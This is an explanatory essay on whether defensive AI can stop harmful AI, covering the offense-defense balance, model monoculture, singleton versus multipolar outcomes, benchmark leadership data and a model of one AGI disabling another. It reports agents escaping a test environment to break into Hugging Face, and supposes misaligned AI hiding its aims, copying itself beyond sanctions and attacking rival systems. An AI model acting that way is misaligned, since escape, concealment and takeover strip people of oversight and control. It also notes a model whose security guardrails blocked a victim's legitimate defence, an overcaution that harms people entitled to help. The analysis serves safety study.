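# Defending against harmful AI with other AI, and how market concentration affects the risk

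## What does it mean for AI to defend against AI?

Defensive AI means AI systems that people use to prevent, detect or stop harm from other AI systems or from people who use AI. Much of it is ordinary computer security. Companies already use AI to look for flaws in their software, watch for intruders and write patches. People also use the term when making a broader argument about the dangers of AI, that good AI systems will stop bad ones. On this view, even if a harmful system were very capable, people could use other systems about as capable against it.

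Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at Meta, defended the claim in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He predicted that progress would be gradual and that many groups would build advanced AI, some of it controllable and safe. If another group's system went rogue, people could use the safe systems against it: "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He argued, for example, that a hostile government's propaganda AI would have to get past a voter's own AI assistant before reaching the voter, and that the assistant would be at least as smart and would filter it out like spam.

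LeCun had proposed a half-joking version in a 2016 Facebook post, which *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes in full. If someone built a malevolent artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad abilities like a person's, he suggested building a narrow AI whose only function was to destroy it. He reasoned that the narrow system would win if both had the same computing resources, because the AGI would have to spend some of its resources on taking over the world. His argument depends heavily on that condition of equal resources.

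The idea has since become an industry position. In *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI*, Bomey and Sabin (2026) reported in September that executives, researchers and security professionals want AI to help write guardrails (limits on what a model may do), secure systems and build safer training environments. They also want AI to investigate and stop agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that go rogue. The chip maker Nvidia had just announced an open-source platform for monitoring agents and possibly quarantining them.

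Using AI to defend against AI is appealing partly because the alternatives look hard. In *Only a good guy with an AI can stop a bad guy*, O'Malley (2026) points out that Chinese models trail American ones by only months, so restraint in one country would not prevent powerful AI from being built. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) add that if AI clearly favoured defenders, governments would depend less on difficult global agreements such as a pause in development.

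### The argument and its premises

Spelled out, the claim is an argument. Its conclusion is that good AI will stop a harmful AI before it does catastrophic damage, and it has four premises:

1. Several AI systems of comparable power exist.
2. Enough of them are safe and do what their operators ask.
3. Defence can keep pace with attack.
4. Someone is able, and has permission, to deploy the defending systems in time.

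The systems in question are mostly foundation models, large general-purpose AI models on which many products and services run. In *the polarity problem draft*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity" to describe whether several systems of comparable power will exist. The outcome is unipolar if one dominant AI system shapes the future, and multipolar if several do and none can overpower the others. LeCun's AI police can exist only if the world is multipolar or the dominant system happens to be the good one.

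A similar but older term is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) uses in *What is a Singleton?* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. The agency could be a superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic, and a universal moral code that enforced itself might also qualify. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. One could form through a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete domination of all rivals. The size of the lead needed depends on what the rivals have. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* cites nuclear weapons as a reason to doubt that even a superintelligent AI would confer such an advantage, because a state can cut its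 nuclear command systems off from outside networks and an attacker would have to disable the arsenal before anyone noticed.

A defensive AI may need more than comparable power. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* says it must keep a strong strategic advantage over any unaligned AI (an AI is aligned when its goals fit those of the people it serves). LeCun envisions rough parity, which is enough only if defending is no harder than attacking. If defenders do need a lasting lead, the argument for balancing AIs against each other begins to undermine itself, because a group of defensive AIs that coordinated well enough to hold that lead might, as AISafety.info notes, amount to a singleton (a single dominant power). That could permanently protect people from misaligned AI, but it would also concentrate power to an extreme degree.

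Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to consider how many safe systems are enough. Suppose each new AGI has a ten per cent chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a ten per cent chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population survives, about ten per cent of it will be aligned, and people will have some advocates and perhaps a place in a coalition. They tentatively prefer the second world, but grant that a long war among AI systems could kill people as bystanders. Their reasoning relies on the law of large numbers, which here requires that each system turn out well or badly independently of the others. With ten independent systems, the chance that none is aligned is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent; with fifty, it is about half of one per cent. But if all the developers use the same flawed method, the systems could all fail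 together, and the chance that none is aligned would stay at 90 per cent however many there are.

The premise about pace concerns the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully, for given resources. The term comes from military studies, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines it by the relative investment each side needs to win. In computer security, the usual argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one unguarded weakness, while defenders have to close them all. The size of this advantage depends on the level of effort. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the attacker finds one at random. The chance that the defender has already repaired that flaw is 1 in 100 if they have repaired one, and 90 in 100 if they have repaired ninety. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use this pattern, which Garfinkel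 and Dafoe described in 2019, to explain why investment on both sides can favour attack at first and defence later.

AI could shift the balance between attack and defence either way. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders and forty-eight more about the character of such conflict. It examines how AI would change each and finds no single answer. In biosecurity, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers have the advantage now and that AI may increase it. Otto and SammyDMartin argue that if attack beats defence in even one domain that suffices for a takeover, good defences in other domains do not help. They call this the "single domain theorem". It follows almost directly from the word "suffices", but which domains, if any, meet that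 condition remains an open question.

Even a safe and capable defensive AI needs someone to deploy it. Otto and SammyDMartin consider the kinds of organisation that might do so, each of which has limits. A security company may have few legal options outside its client's own servers. A police force can act only after a crime has occurred, and only on its state's territory. Armies and secret services can reach further, but they risk escalation. A harmful AI, meanwhile, can break into servers and pay people with stolen money. Lawful defenders also have advantages, including public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, so their legal limits need not be decisive.

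The permission problem has already come up in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Bomey and Sabin report that when Hugging Face tried to assess the attack with American models, it ran into their guardrails. It could not use Mythos, a model that Anthropic had designed to limit its answers to certain security requests to prevent misuse, so it turned to a Chinese model. A precaution against attackers thus kept a strong system from a victim that had every right to defend itself. Slow adoption can also keep defenders from using strong systems, even when no rule stops them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many organisations struggle to implement even basic security practices.

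### What a defensive AI would do

People can use defensive AI to find and fix weaknesses before an attack. During an attack, it can detect that something is wrong and respond, for instance by cutting off a compromised machine. Afterwards, it can help people recover. These stages also apply outside computing. For an engineered disease, prevention includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, which needs no AI, and detection means watching for unfamiliar pathogens. AI could speed up vaccine design as a response, while recovery would depend a good deal on factories and hospitals.

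The main reason to use AI during an attack is speed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes "flash attacks", in which an AI compromises a system in minutes, before human defenders can react. But reacting quickly may do little about the worst cases. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) examines this with a mathematical model of finance. Systemic risk is the risk that one failure, or many at once, disables a whole system such as finance and not just one firm. In the model, defenders can use AI for detection while agents are running or for prevention beforehand. Detection and response contain ordinary, reversible losses. Only prevention reduces losses that are both systemic and irreversible, because detection has no direct effect on a sudden jump into crisis. The paper recommends finding and removing actions that agents could take, keeping configurations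 minimal and fixing hard limits in advance. The result is a theorem that depends on the model's assumptions, but it is plausible because detecting an irreversible loss does not undo it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that work on defensive capabilities may also speed up offensive ones. An AI that finds software flaws to repair can also find flaws to exploit, so it matters a great deal whether defenders or attackers get it first.

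### Rogue systems and human attackers

"Bad AI" can mean an AI system that does harm in pursuit of its own goals, or an obedient one that a person uses to do harm. Writers on AI safety usually call the first problem misalignment and the second misuse.

An AI can be misaligned without anyone having designed it to be evil. Muehlhauser's main reply to LeCun in 2016 was that this had always been the worry, and he quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation. If a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. For example, a system told to maximise a factory's output might drain the reservoir if its objective doesn't include water.

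Fear of punishment prevents some attacks by criminals and governments. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that an AI outside human control might not respond to threats at all, and that sanctions, legal liability and even military force could lose their effect once the AI could copy itself and secure its own computing power. The paper adds that developers currently train AI on the practices defenders use to detect malicious behaviour, so a rogue system might know the methods for catching it.

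Owners also differ in whether they would consent to intervention. An owner who has lost control of an AI will normally want help stopping it. When the owner directs the attack, or does not believe the system is dangerous, Otto and SammyDMartin think perhaps only an official police AI could lawfully intervene, and only after the system had broken a law. They also doubt that a misaligned AI would always behave the same way. It might hide its aims for years while companies and governments came to depend on it, which would make detection the hard part. Or it might attack early and clumsily because it expected its developer to replace it within months, in which case defenders would need hardened systems more than insight into its motives.

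### Three meanings of "concentration"

The number of AI systems and their independence from one another matter throughout the argument. People often discuss both as "concentration", but that word covers three separate things: how many companies develop foundation models, how use is shared among those companies, and how alike the models are. Economists use "market concentration" for the second, meaning the degree to which a few companies hold most of a market. When many users rely on the same model, or on models that behave alike, this is usually called "monoculture".

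A market can have many AI companies and still be vulnerable to a single failure. Suppose ten companies each have a tenth of the market, which makes it competitive by any ordinary measure, but all ten trained their models on much the same data with much the same methods, and a certain kind of forged invoice fools every model. A criminal who discovers the trick can use it on every company's customers, just as if there were a single supplier. Conversely, one company could sell several models with quite different weaknesses. And if twenty companies developed models but nine in ten users chose the same company, a breakdown there would stop most of the work that depended on AI.

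Using several AI models for defence helps less when they make the same mistakes. Two models that each miss one attack in twenty will both miss the same attack one time in 400 if their misses are independent, but one time in twenty if their misses coincide. Adding eight more models with the same blind spot would not lower that rate. Researchers can measure how far real models share their errors. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* argues that a fleet of identical AI monitors is also a monoculture, and proposes building monitors on different underlying systems instead of running more copies of one.

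LeCun also wants diversity, which he told Fridman "is better". He expects open models to supply it, because communities with different values can each adjust a model to suit themselves. Those adjustments vary a model's opinions and manners, but they may leave its weaknesses in place. A hundred adjusted versions of one open-weight model (a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) could give different political opinions and still all accept the same forged invoice as real.

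## Why was a single dominant AI expected, and does the evidence support it?

Good AI systems can stop a bad one only if it is not far more powerful than they are. For years, several of the best-known writers on the subject thought that one system, or the project that controlled it, would probably get so far ahead that nobody could oppose it. In 2006, Bostrom explained what people would lose if the winner turned out badly. When a single state goes wrong, other states may overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or give its reformers an example to follow. These protections disappear under a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, because there are no outsiders.

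His expectation rested only partly on AI. He pointed to the trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, nation states and international organisations, and to problems such as arms races that independent powers may be unable to solve. Better surveillance could make a singleton easier to run, while encryption could make a centralised one harder to form. AI offered a more direct route to a singleton, because whoever gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough could use that lead to keep everyone else from catching up.

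### The argument for a single winner

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, defended this route against the economist Robin Hanson in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008. He developed it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), and Bostrom set out a version at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). The argument has four steps:

1. An AI that is good enough at AI research can improve itself or build a better successor, which is better still at the research. This is recursive self-improvement, or RSI.
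2. The improvement is so fast that whoever starts first gets far ahead before any rival reaches the same stage.
3. A lead of that size is a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The leader uses it to stop its rivals.

Bostrom described the speed at which an AI's intelligence grows as the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Once the AI does most of the work itself, the effort rises with its intelligence, and progress accelerates unless the difficulty rises as quickly. He thought the number of winning projects depended on this speed. If an AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in hours, days or weeks, two independent projects would be unlikely to make the transition at the same time. If the transition took decades, several projects probably would. If it took months or a few years, either outcome could occur.

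Yudkowsky expected AI to improve quickly, partly because of human evolution. The step from ape-like ancestors to humans was short by evolutionary standards but brought much greater abilities, which suggested to him that the returns on improving a mind do not run out quickly.

Bostrom also gave reasons why an AI would keep a lead better than a human organisation, and a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), sets them out. Large organisations become inefficient because their members pursue their own interests and messages pass through many layers. Employees also leave and take secrets with them. The parts of an AI could all share its goals, so it might grow without these problems. People who had the chance to dominate the world might hold back because they had limited ambitions, were unsure of success or could not agree among themselves.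 Bostrom expected such restraints to be weaker in an AI.

Wu accepts much of this but denies that it makes a single winner certain. An AI with several goals might find better ways to meet them than ruling the world. Secrecy stops rivals from copying a discovery, but they could still make it independently. A rival might also be working in secret, and a leader cannot disable a project it does not know about. The argument can therefore fail at several points, though these objections don't establish how likely that is.

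### When a small lead becomes a large one

Much of the disagreement is about whether a head start grows, and a simple model shows what that depends on. Let *I* be a system's ability at AI research, and suppose it grows at the rate dI/dt = c·Iᵖ, where *c* is a constant and *p* measures how much each gain speeds up the next. Suppose also that two projects follow this same path, three months apart.

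If *p* is 1, growth is exponential and the leader stays ahead by a constant factor of 2^(3/*T*), where *T* is the doubling time in months. The leader is about 1.7 times as capable as its rival if the doubling time is four months, and more than 8,000 times as capable if it is one week.

If *p* is greater than 1, the factor itself grows. When *p* is 2, ability grows without limit as a definite date approaches. If that date is month 12 for the leader and month 15 for its rival, the leader is 1.5 times as able as its rival in month 6 and four times as able in month 11.

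If *p* is less than 1, the rival gradually catches up. When *p* is one half, ability grows with the square of time, and the leader's advantage shrinks from a factor of 1.8 after one year to 1.1 after five. No real project would follow any of these curves for long, but they show that a lead of a few months becomes overwhelming only if ability doubles in far less time than that, or if research gets easier as the researcher gets better.

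Today's methods make very short doubling times difficult. A better model usually requires a new training run, and training runs need chips and electricity, which take months or years to add. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July 2026, another in August or September and a third in September or October. At that rate, a company with a three-month lead might finish two or three new models before its rival matched the model it started with. An AI could improve its tools and working methods more quickly, since that needs no retraining, but nobody knows how far such improvements would go.

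It is less clear whether research gets easier or harder with each gain. The index that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to compare models has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while companies have greatly increased the computing power they use for training. That looks like diminishing returns, since ever larger inputs produced the same yearly gain. But the units of the index are arbitrary, and nobody has shown that ten points at the top represent the same improvement as ten points lower down.

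### Whether rivals could keep up

Hanson doubted that one project could get so far ahead. He thought progress came mostly from many small innovations scattered across the economy, and that a capable mind needed a great store of detailed knowledge more than one brilliant design. No single team produces most of those innovations or that knowledge. Farming and industry each made the human economy grow many times faster, and the groups that began them did well but did not end up ruling everyone else. Hanson accepted that another such jump might come and that the economy might then double in months or even weeks, but he expected much of the world to share in the growth.

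Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to redesign itself was unlike a farm or a factory. Human groups trade because each lacks things that the others have, and an AI that could do everything itself might need no partners. His reply holds only if one system can do without the rest of the economy, including the factories that make its chips.

The engineer Eric Drexler questioned the picture of a self-improving machine in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described AI development as a set of research tasks that people could automate one at a time with separate tools. Development could then speed up enormously without any one system improving itself or having its own plans. He also argued that a hostile superintelligence would not necessarily overthrow a world that had prepared for it, because very capable AI services would already be available for defence. His account fits the way AI companies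 now work better than the older picture does. It still allows for a dominant company, since one company could own the best collection of tools.

Past technology races give mixed evidence on whether a technical lead turns into control. Wu notes that the first atomic bomb came seven years after scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and that the United States did not dominate the world even when it alone had the bomb. He adds that rivals need only enough of a new technology to resist, which usually takes less time than preparing to conquer. But he also notes that Europeans with ships and guns defeated peoples in the Americas, Africa, Asia and Australia who had nothing comparable. Those peoples had no prospect of building comparable weapons in time, whereas the Soviet Union was only four years behind the United States with the bomb.

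A leader also has to be stronger than its rivals combined. Suppose three projects each have 60 per cent of the leader's strength. The leader could defeat any one of them, but together they would have 1.8 times its strength. They would need to notice the danger early and trust each other enough to act together, and they might not have time if the leader could win within days.

### Who has led since 2023

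So far, no AI developer has pulled far ahead of the others. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to hold the lead in turn up to June 2026. According to Epoch AI, these 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

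The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times. Often, however, OpenAI was only replacing its own model. Epoch's list of record-setting models contains nine changes from one company to another up to June 2026, and the release dates show how long each company stayed in front:

| Company in the lead | Took the lead | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|
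| Anthropic | February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 200 |
| Google DeepMind | March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | |

OpenAI led on about 80 per cent of the days between February 2024 and June 2026, including seven months in a row, so the seven-week median makes the contest look more even than it was. But OpenAI never managed to stop other companies from overtaking it.

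Some of the changes in the lead were too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead by scoring 126.5 against 126.2, when the margin of error on each score was several points. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in one edition of the index but finished just behind it in another. Epoch says that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

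The leading company has kept changing since then. Globaia, which maintains a public dashboard based on Epoch's data, counts 12 such changes up to November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Google's Gemini 4 models had led shortly before. The best model also varied with the task. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 per cent on a programming test, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 61.2. On a test of business tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 53.9 per cent to Fable's 51.4.

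Developers outside the leading companies are further behind, but by months rather than years. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026, compared with three months in the same organisation's October 2025 analysis. A July release suggests that the lag changed little in the following weeks. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3, a level that a closed model first passed in March. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models as a group have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

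### What the rankings leave out

A lead on a benchmark may say little about whether a model could overpower a rival. The index measures how well models do on tests, and its designers set the scale by fixing one model at 130 and another at 150. A five-point lead might mean that one model can break into a rival's data centre and the other can't, or it might make no practical difference. Power also depends on money, allies and, above all, the number of chips a company has to run its models on. Globaia reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August 2026. Someone who downloaded an equally good model but could afford to run only ten copies would be no match for them.

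The rankings also leave out most unreleased models, which may be stronger than anything on sale. There is now evidence for this. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with looser restrictions. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that it was a variant of the second of three models Anthropic had finished since July, so the company already had the third. Outside evaluators had also tested an early version of the second model that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

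A public ranking therefore partly reflects who chose to release a model first. A company that kept its best system for its own research could pull ahead without outsiders knowing. The gap between companies could also be smaller than it looks, because one that seems to be behind may have a better system it hasn't released.

The record's largest limitation is that it mostly covers years in which people did nearly all AI research, while the argument for a single winner is about what happens once AI does that research. Even if seventeen leads among human-run projects were short, a later lead could still be permanent once AI does the research.

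### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this. It divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and rated each month how much of the work Claude did. According to Globaia's summary, Claude led 1 per cent of the work in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August, meaning that it carried out the bulk of a task from a general request and a person then signed off on the result. Claude did not yet do any of the work entirely by itself. Claude made the ratings itself, but they matched those of staff exactly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for two members of staff rating the same task.

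In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing what to work on. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both AI capabilities and alignment.

Such figures measure who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Suppose a project takes ten weeks and AI makes half of it instantaneous. The other half still takes people five weeks, so the project goes only twice as fast. Staff estimates are also a poor guide. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey about automated research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the survey's sample size and question framing.

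METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's own data and reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Anthropic's version of the capabilities index alone gave 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model said they worked about 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

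Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements and doubts. Anthropic said the removed material could speed up other AI developers, so it evidently believes rivals could use its methods if they learned them. This belief is closer to Hanson's view of how knowledge spreads than to the idea of a leader nobody can copy.

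AI could double the speed of research once without causing an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires a self-sustaining feedback loop, in which each improvement in AI speeds up research enough that the next one takes no longer to arrive than the last, even if the supply of people and chips stops growing. In the simple model above, this means *p* must be at least 1.

Globaia notes that METR's report does not yet show whether the faster pace comes from such a loop or is a one-time jump. Its dashboard also cites forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who calculate that 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate if the doubled pace holds, and four or five if each gain speeds up the next. They lean towards the second scenario and expect an AI that can match the best human AI researchers at some point in 2027. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had given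 the pace that METR found less than a 4 per cent chance. Other commentators think a single large training run may explain much of the jump.

Whether one company becomes dominant depends heavily on whether it alone speeds up. If all companies speed up, a rival four months behind stays four months behind, but each month now brings more progress. Four months of progress was 5 index points at Anthropic's old pace of about 15 points a year, and is nearly 10 at its recent pace of about 29. If only the leader speeds up this much, it makes two years of progress for each year its rivals make, and the gap widens every month.

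METR studied only one company, so nobody can yet say which of these is happening. Part of Anthropic's faster progress may have been catching up rather than pulling ahead, since Epoch's list shows no record by an Anthropic model between June 2024 and June 2026. When METR added models from other companies to its calculation, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR thought this lower figure might be nearer the truth if Anthropic had been behind in 2025, but too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests. The blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when one counts the models Anthropic has kept to itself.

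Copying may also limit a leader's advantage. The AI Futures Project thinks China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher and build its own within a few months. That might keep several powers in the race, unless a lead of a few months were enough to win it.

The evidence so far fits a world of several comparable AI systems better than one with a single dominant AI, and a modest lead does not seem to grow by itself. Whether this will remain true over the next few years is much less certain. It depends on how much AI can improve AI in the few weeks or months that a leader is ahead, and the best measurement of how quickly AI can do this comes from a single company and is only weeks old.

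### Losing control to many systems

People could lose control to AI systems even if no single system dominates the others. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, allows for this because it asks whether AI systems that seek power against their designers' wishes could permanently disempower humanity in aggregate. For example, twenty AI systems might run most companies, armies and public offices, with none able to overpower another and none taking instructions from people any longer. That world would be multipolar, but humans would have no more say in it than under a singleton.

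Wu thinks that people would nonetheless be safer among many AI systems than under one. If one system tried to exterminate humanity, another might intervene because it expected its rival to benefit. But this motive would protect humans only when their survival served the interests of one of the competing systems. LeCun's defence requires some of the powerful systems to aim to protect people.

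## When can a later AI defend itself against an earlier one?

The leading AI companies have mostly been weeks or months apart. The danger of such a gap depends on how fast the leading system could disable its rivals and how fast they could protect themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein express this comparison as a formula they call the Lag-Attack-Defense model.

They apply it to AGIs that plan strategically, seek power and can improve themselves. A system like that would have a reason to disable any rival that might later get in its way, and a rival that foresaw this would have a reason to prepare. In the simplest version there are only two systems, a leader that attacks as soon as it can and a follower that defends as soon as it can. Four lengths of time decide the outcome:

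- **Takeoff time (TT)** runs from the moment an AGI comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- **Lag time (LT)** is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- **Attack time (AT)** is how long a system needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time (DT)** is how long a system needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

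An attack here means any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has not completed a defence. A completed defence always holds.

### Why a lag hurts the defender

Count from the day the leader's takeoff begins. The leader attacks after TT + AT. The follower begins its own takeoff LT later, so its defence is ready after LT + TT + DT. The leader wins if its attack comes first:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

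Takeoff time appears on both sides, and subtracting it leaves:

AT < LT + DT

If the later AI loses, the outcome is unipolar. Otherwise both systems survive and the outcome is multipolar. The later AI loses if defending takes longer than attacking, even when there is no lag between the two systems. It also loses if it lags behind the earlier AI by more time than an attack takes, even if it can defend itself instantly.

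The numbers in the following two examples are made up and do not come from the paper. Suppose the lag is 120 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 60. Counting from the end of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes on day 30, but the follower's defence would not be ready until day 180. The follower loses before it has finished its takeoff. Now suppose the lag is 10 days, an attack takes 60 and a defence takes 20. The defence is ready on day 30, a month before the attack.

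It is surprising that takeoff time cancels out, because Bostrom treated the speed of takeoff as one of the main influences on how many projects would win. He also thought its shape mattered. In an example that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where progress speeds up sharply, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival's progress speeds up. Bostrom concluded that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the shape of takeoff makes no difference, because timing alone determines whether an attack succeeds, however much more capable the attacker is.

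Takeoff time cancels only because both systems are assumed to take equally long. If the follower's takeoff lasted 20 days longer, that would have the same effect as 20 more days of lag. The other times may also depend on takeoff. A leader that was already superintelligent when it began to plan would probably need less time to attack, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise. A slow takeoff also gives people outside the contest time to act. IAPS thinks that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably let China notice and respond, unless a breakthrough took it by surprise. So takeoff speed can matter even when takeoff time cancels, but only through its effect on the other three times or on people the model leaves out.

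### From guesses about time to probabilities

Nobody knows how long these attacks and defences would take. One way to proceed is to guess how likely each ordering of the three times is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give sample probabilities for someone who is confident that the lag will last months while attacks and defences take days, and who expects a defence to take about half as long as an attack:

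| Longest | Middle | Shortest | Sample probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | Attack | Defence | 0.70 | Leader wins |
| Lag | Defence | Attack | 0.20 | Leader wins |
| Defence | Attack | Lag | 0.01 | Leader wins |
| Defence | Lag | Attack | 0.01 | Leader wins |
| Attack | Lag | Defence | 0.04 | Uncertain |
| Attack | Defence | Lag | 0.04 | Uncertain |

The four orderings in which the leader is sure to win have a combined probability of 0.92. This is a lower bound, because the leader can also win when the attack takes longest. For example, if the lag is eight days and the defence takes five, an attack that takes ten days still succeeds, but one that takes 20 fails. Orderings in which the lag is longer than the attack account for 0.91 of the 0.92, so the result follows almost entirely from the starting belief that the lag will last months and the attack days.

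The other method gives each time a mean and a standard deviation, which measures its spread. In one of the paper's examples, all three times follow normal distributions (bell curves). The means are 15 for the lag, 30 for the attack and 3 for the defence, and the standard deviations are 3, 3 and 1. The leader wins if LT + DT − AT is greater than zero. The mean of that quantity is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12, and if the three times vary independently, its standard deviation is the square root of 3² + 3² + 1², or about 4.4. Zero is therefore about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of a unipolar outcome is about 0.003. When the means are 60, 6 and 3 instead, the chance is almost 1.

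Such small probabilities are sensitive to the assumptions. If the standard deviations in the first example were three times as large, the leader's chance would rise from 0.3 per cent to about 18 per cent. If the standard deviations stayed the same but the average attack took 15 days instead of 30, the chance would be about 75 per cent. Because so little is known, a careful forecaster would have to use large standard deviations, and would rarely get an answer close to zero or one.

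Recent model releases give at best a rough idea of how far behind a later AGI would be. New models have typically held first place for about seven weeks. If AGIs appeared 50 days apart and a defence took 20 days, the later one would survive only if the attack took more than 70 days to prepare. A system four months behind, as the best open-weight models are, would survive only if the attack took more than about 140 days.

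A given head start is more dangerous when AI is faster, even if attack and defence speed up equally. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider an attack that takes 100 days, a defence that takes 50 and a lag of 51 days between the two systems, in which case the leader wins by a single day. If both systems had fewer resources and took 50 per cent longer to do anything, the attack would take 150 days and the defence 75. The follower would then be ready after 126 days and would survive. If both systems were ten times as fast as these slower ones, the attack would take 15 days and the defence seven and a half. The lag would still be 51 days, because it depends on when developers built each system, so the leader would win easily.

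### What the model assumes

The simple model rests on eight assumptions:

1. The leader can only attack or get on with its other goals, and the follower can only defend or get on with its own.
2. Each system acts as soon as it is able to.
3. Each knows which of them is ahead.
4. There are only two systems.
5. Chance plays no part in whether an attack succeeds.
6. There is only one round.
7. Each system chooses without knowing what the other has chosen.
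8. The systems cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four in detail and sketch what might happen without the others.

A leader that weighs up its options may decide not to attack. Let *V* be the value it places on winning, *F* the value of attacking and failing, and *N* the value of not attacking. If it thinks its chance of success is *p*, it attacks when pV + (1 − p)F > N, or equivalently when p > (N − F)/(V − F). Suppose winning is worth 100, not attacking 60 and failing 40. The leader then attacks if it thinks its chance of success is better than one in three. If failing is worth 0 instead, it needs a chance better than 60 per cent. If failing is no worse than not attacking, any chance of success is enough. The follower should nearly always try to defend itself, because failing leaves it hardly worse off than not trying.

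Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to attack unless it would lose a great deal by failing. They therefore suggest giving AGIs more to lose if an attack fails, for example by building them to benefit from trading with one another. They also suggest giving AGIs goals that total control would do little to advance, which a developer could do by making an AGI care much less about the distant future. Readers who discussed the paper online asked why a company that had carelessly built an unfriendly AI would have taken this precaution. This is a good question because the proposal works only if the most careless developer adopts it.

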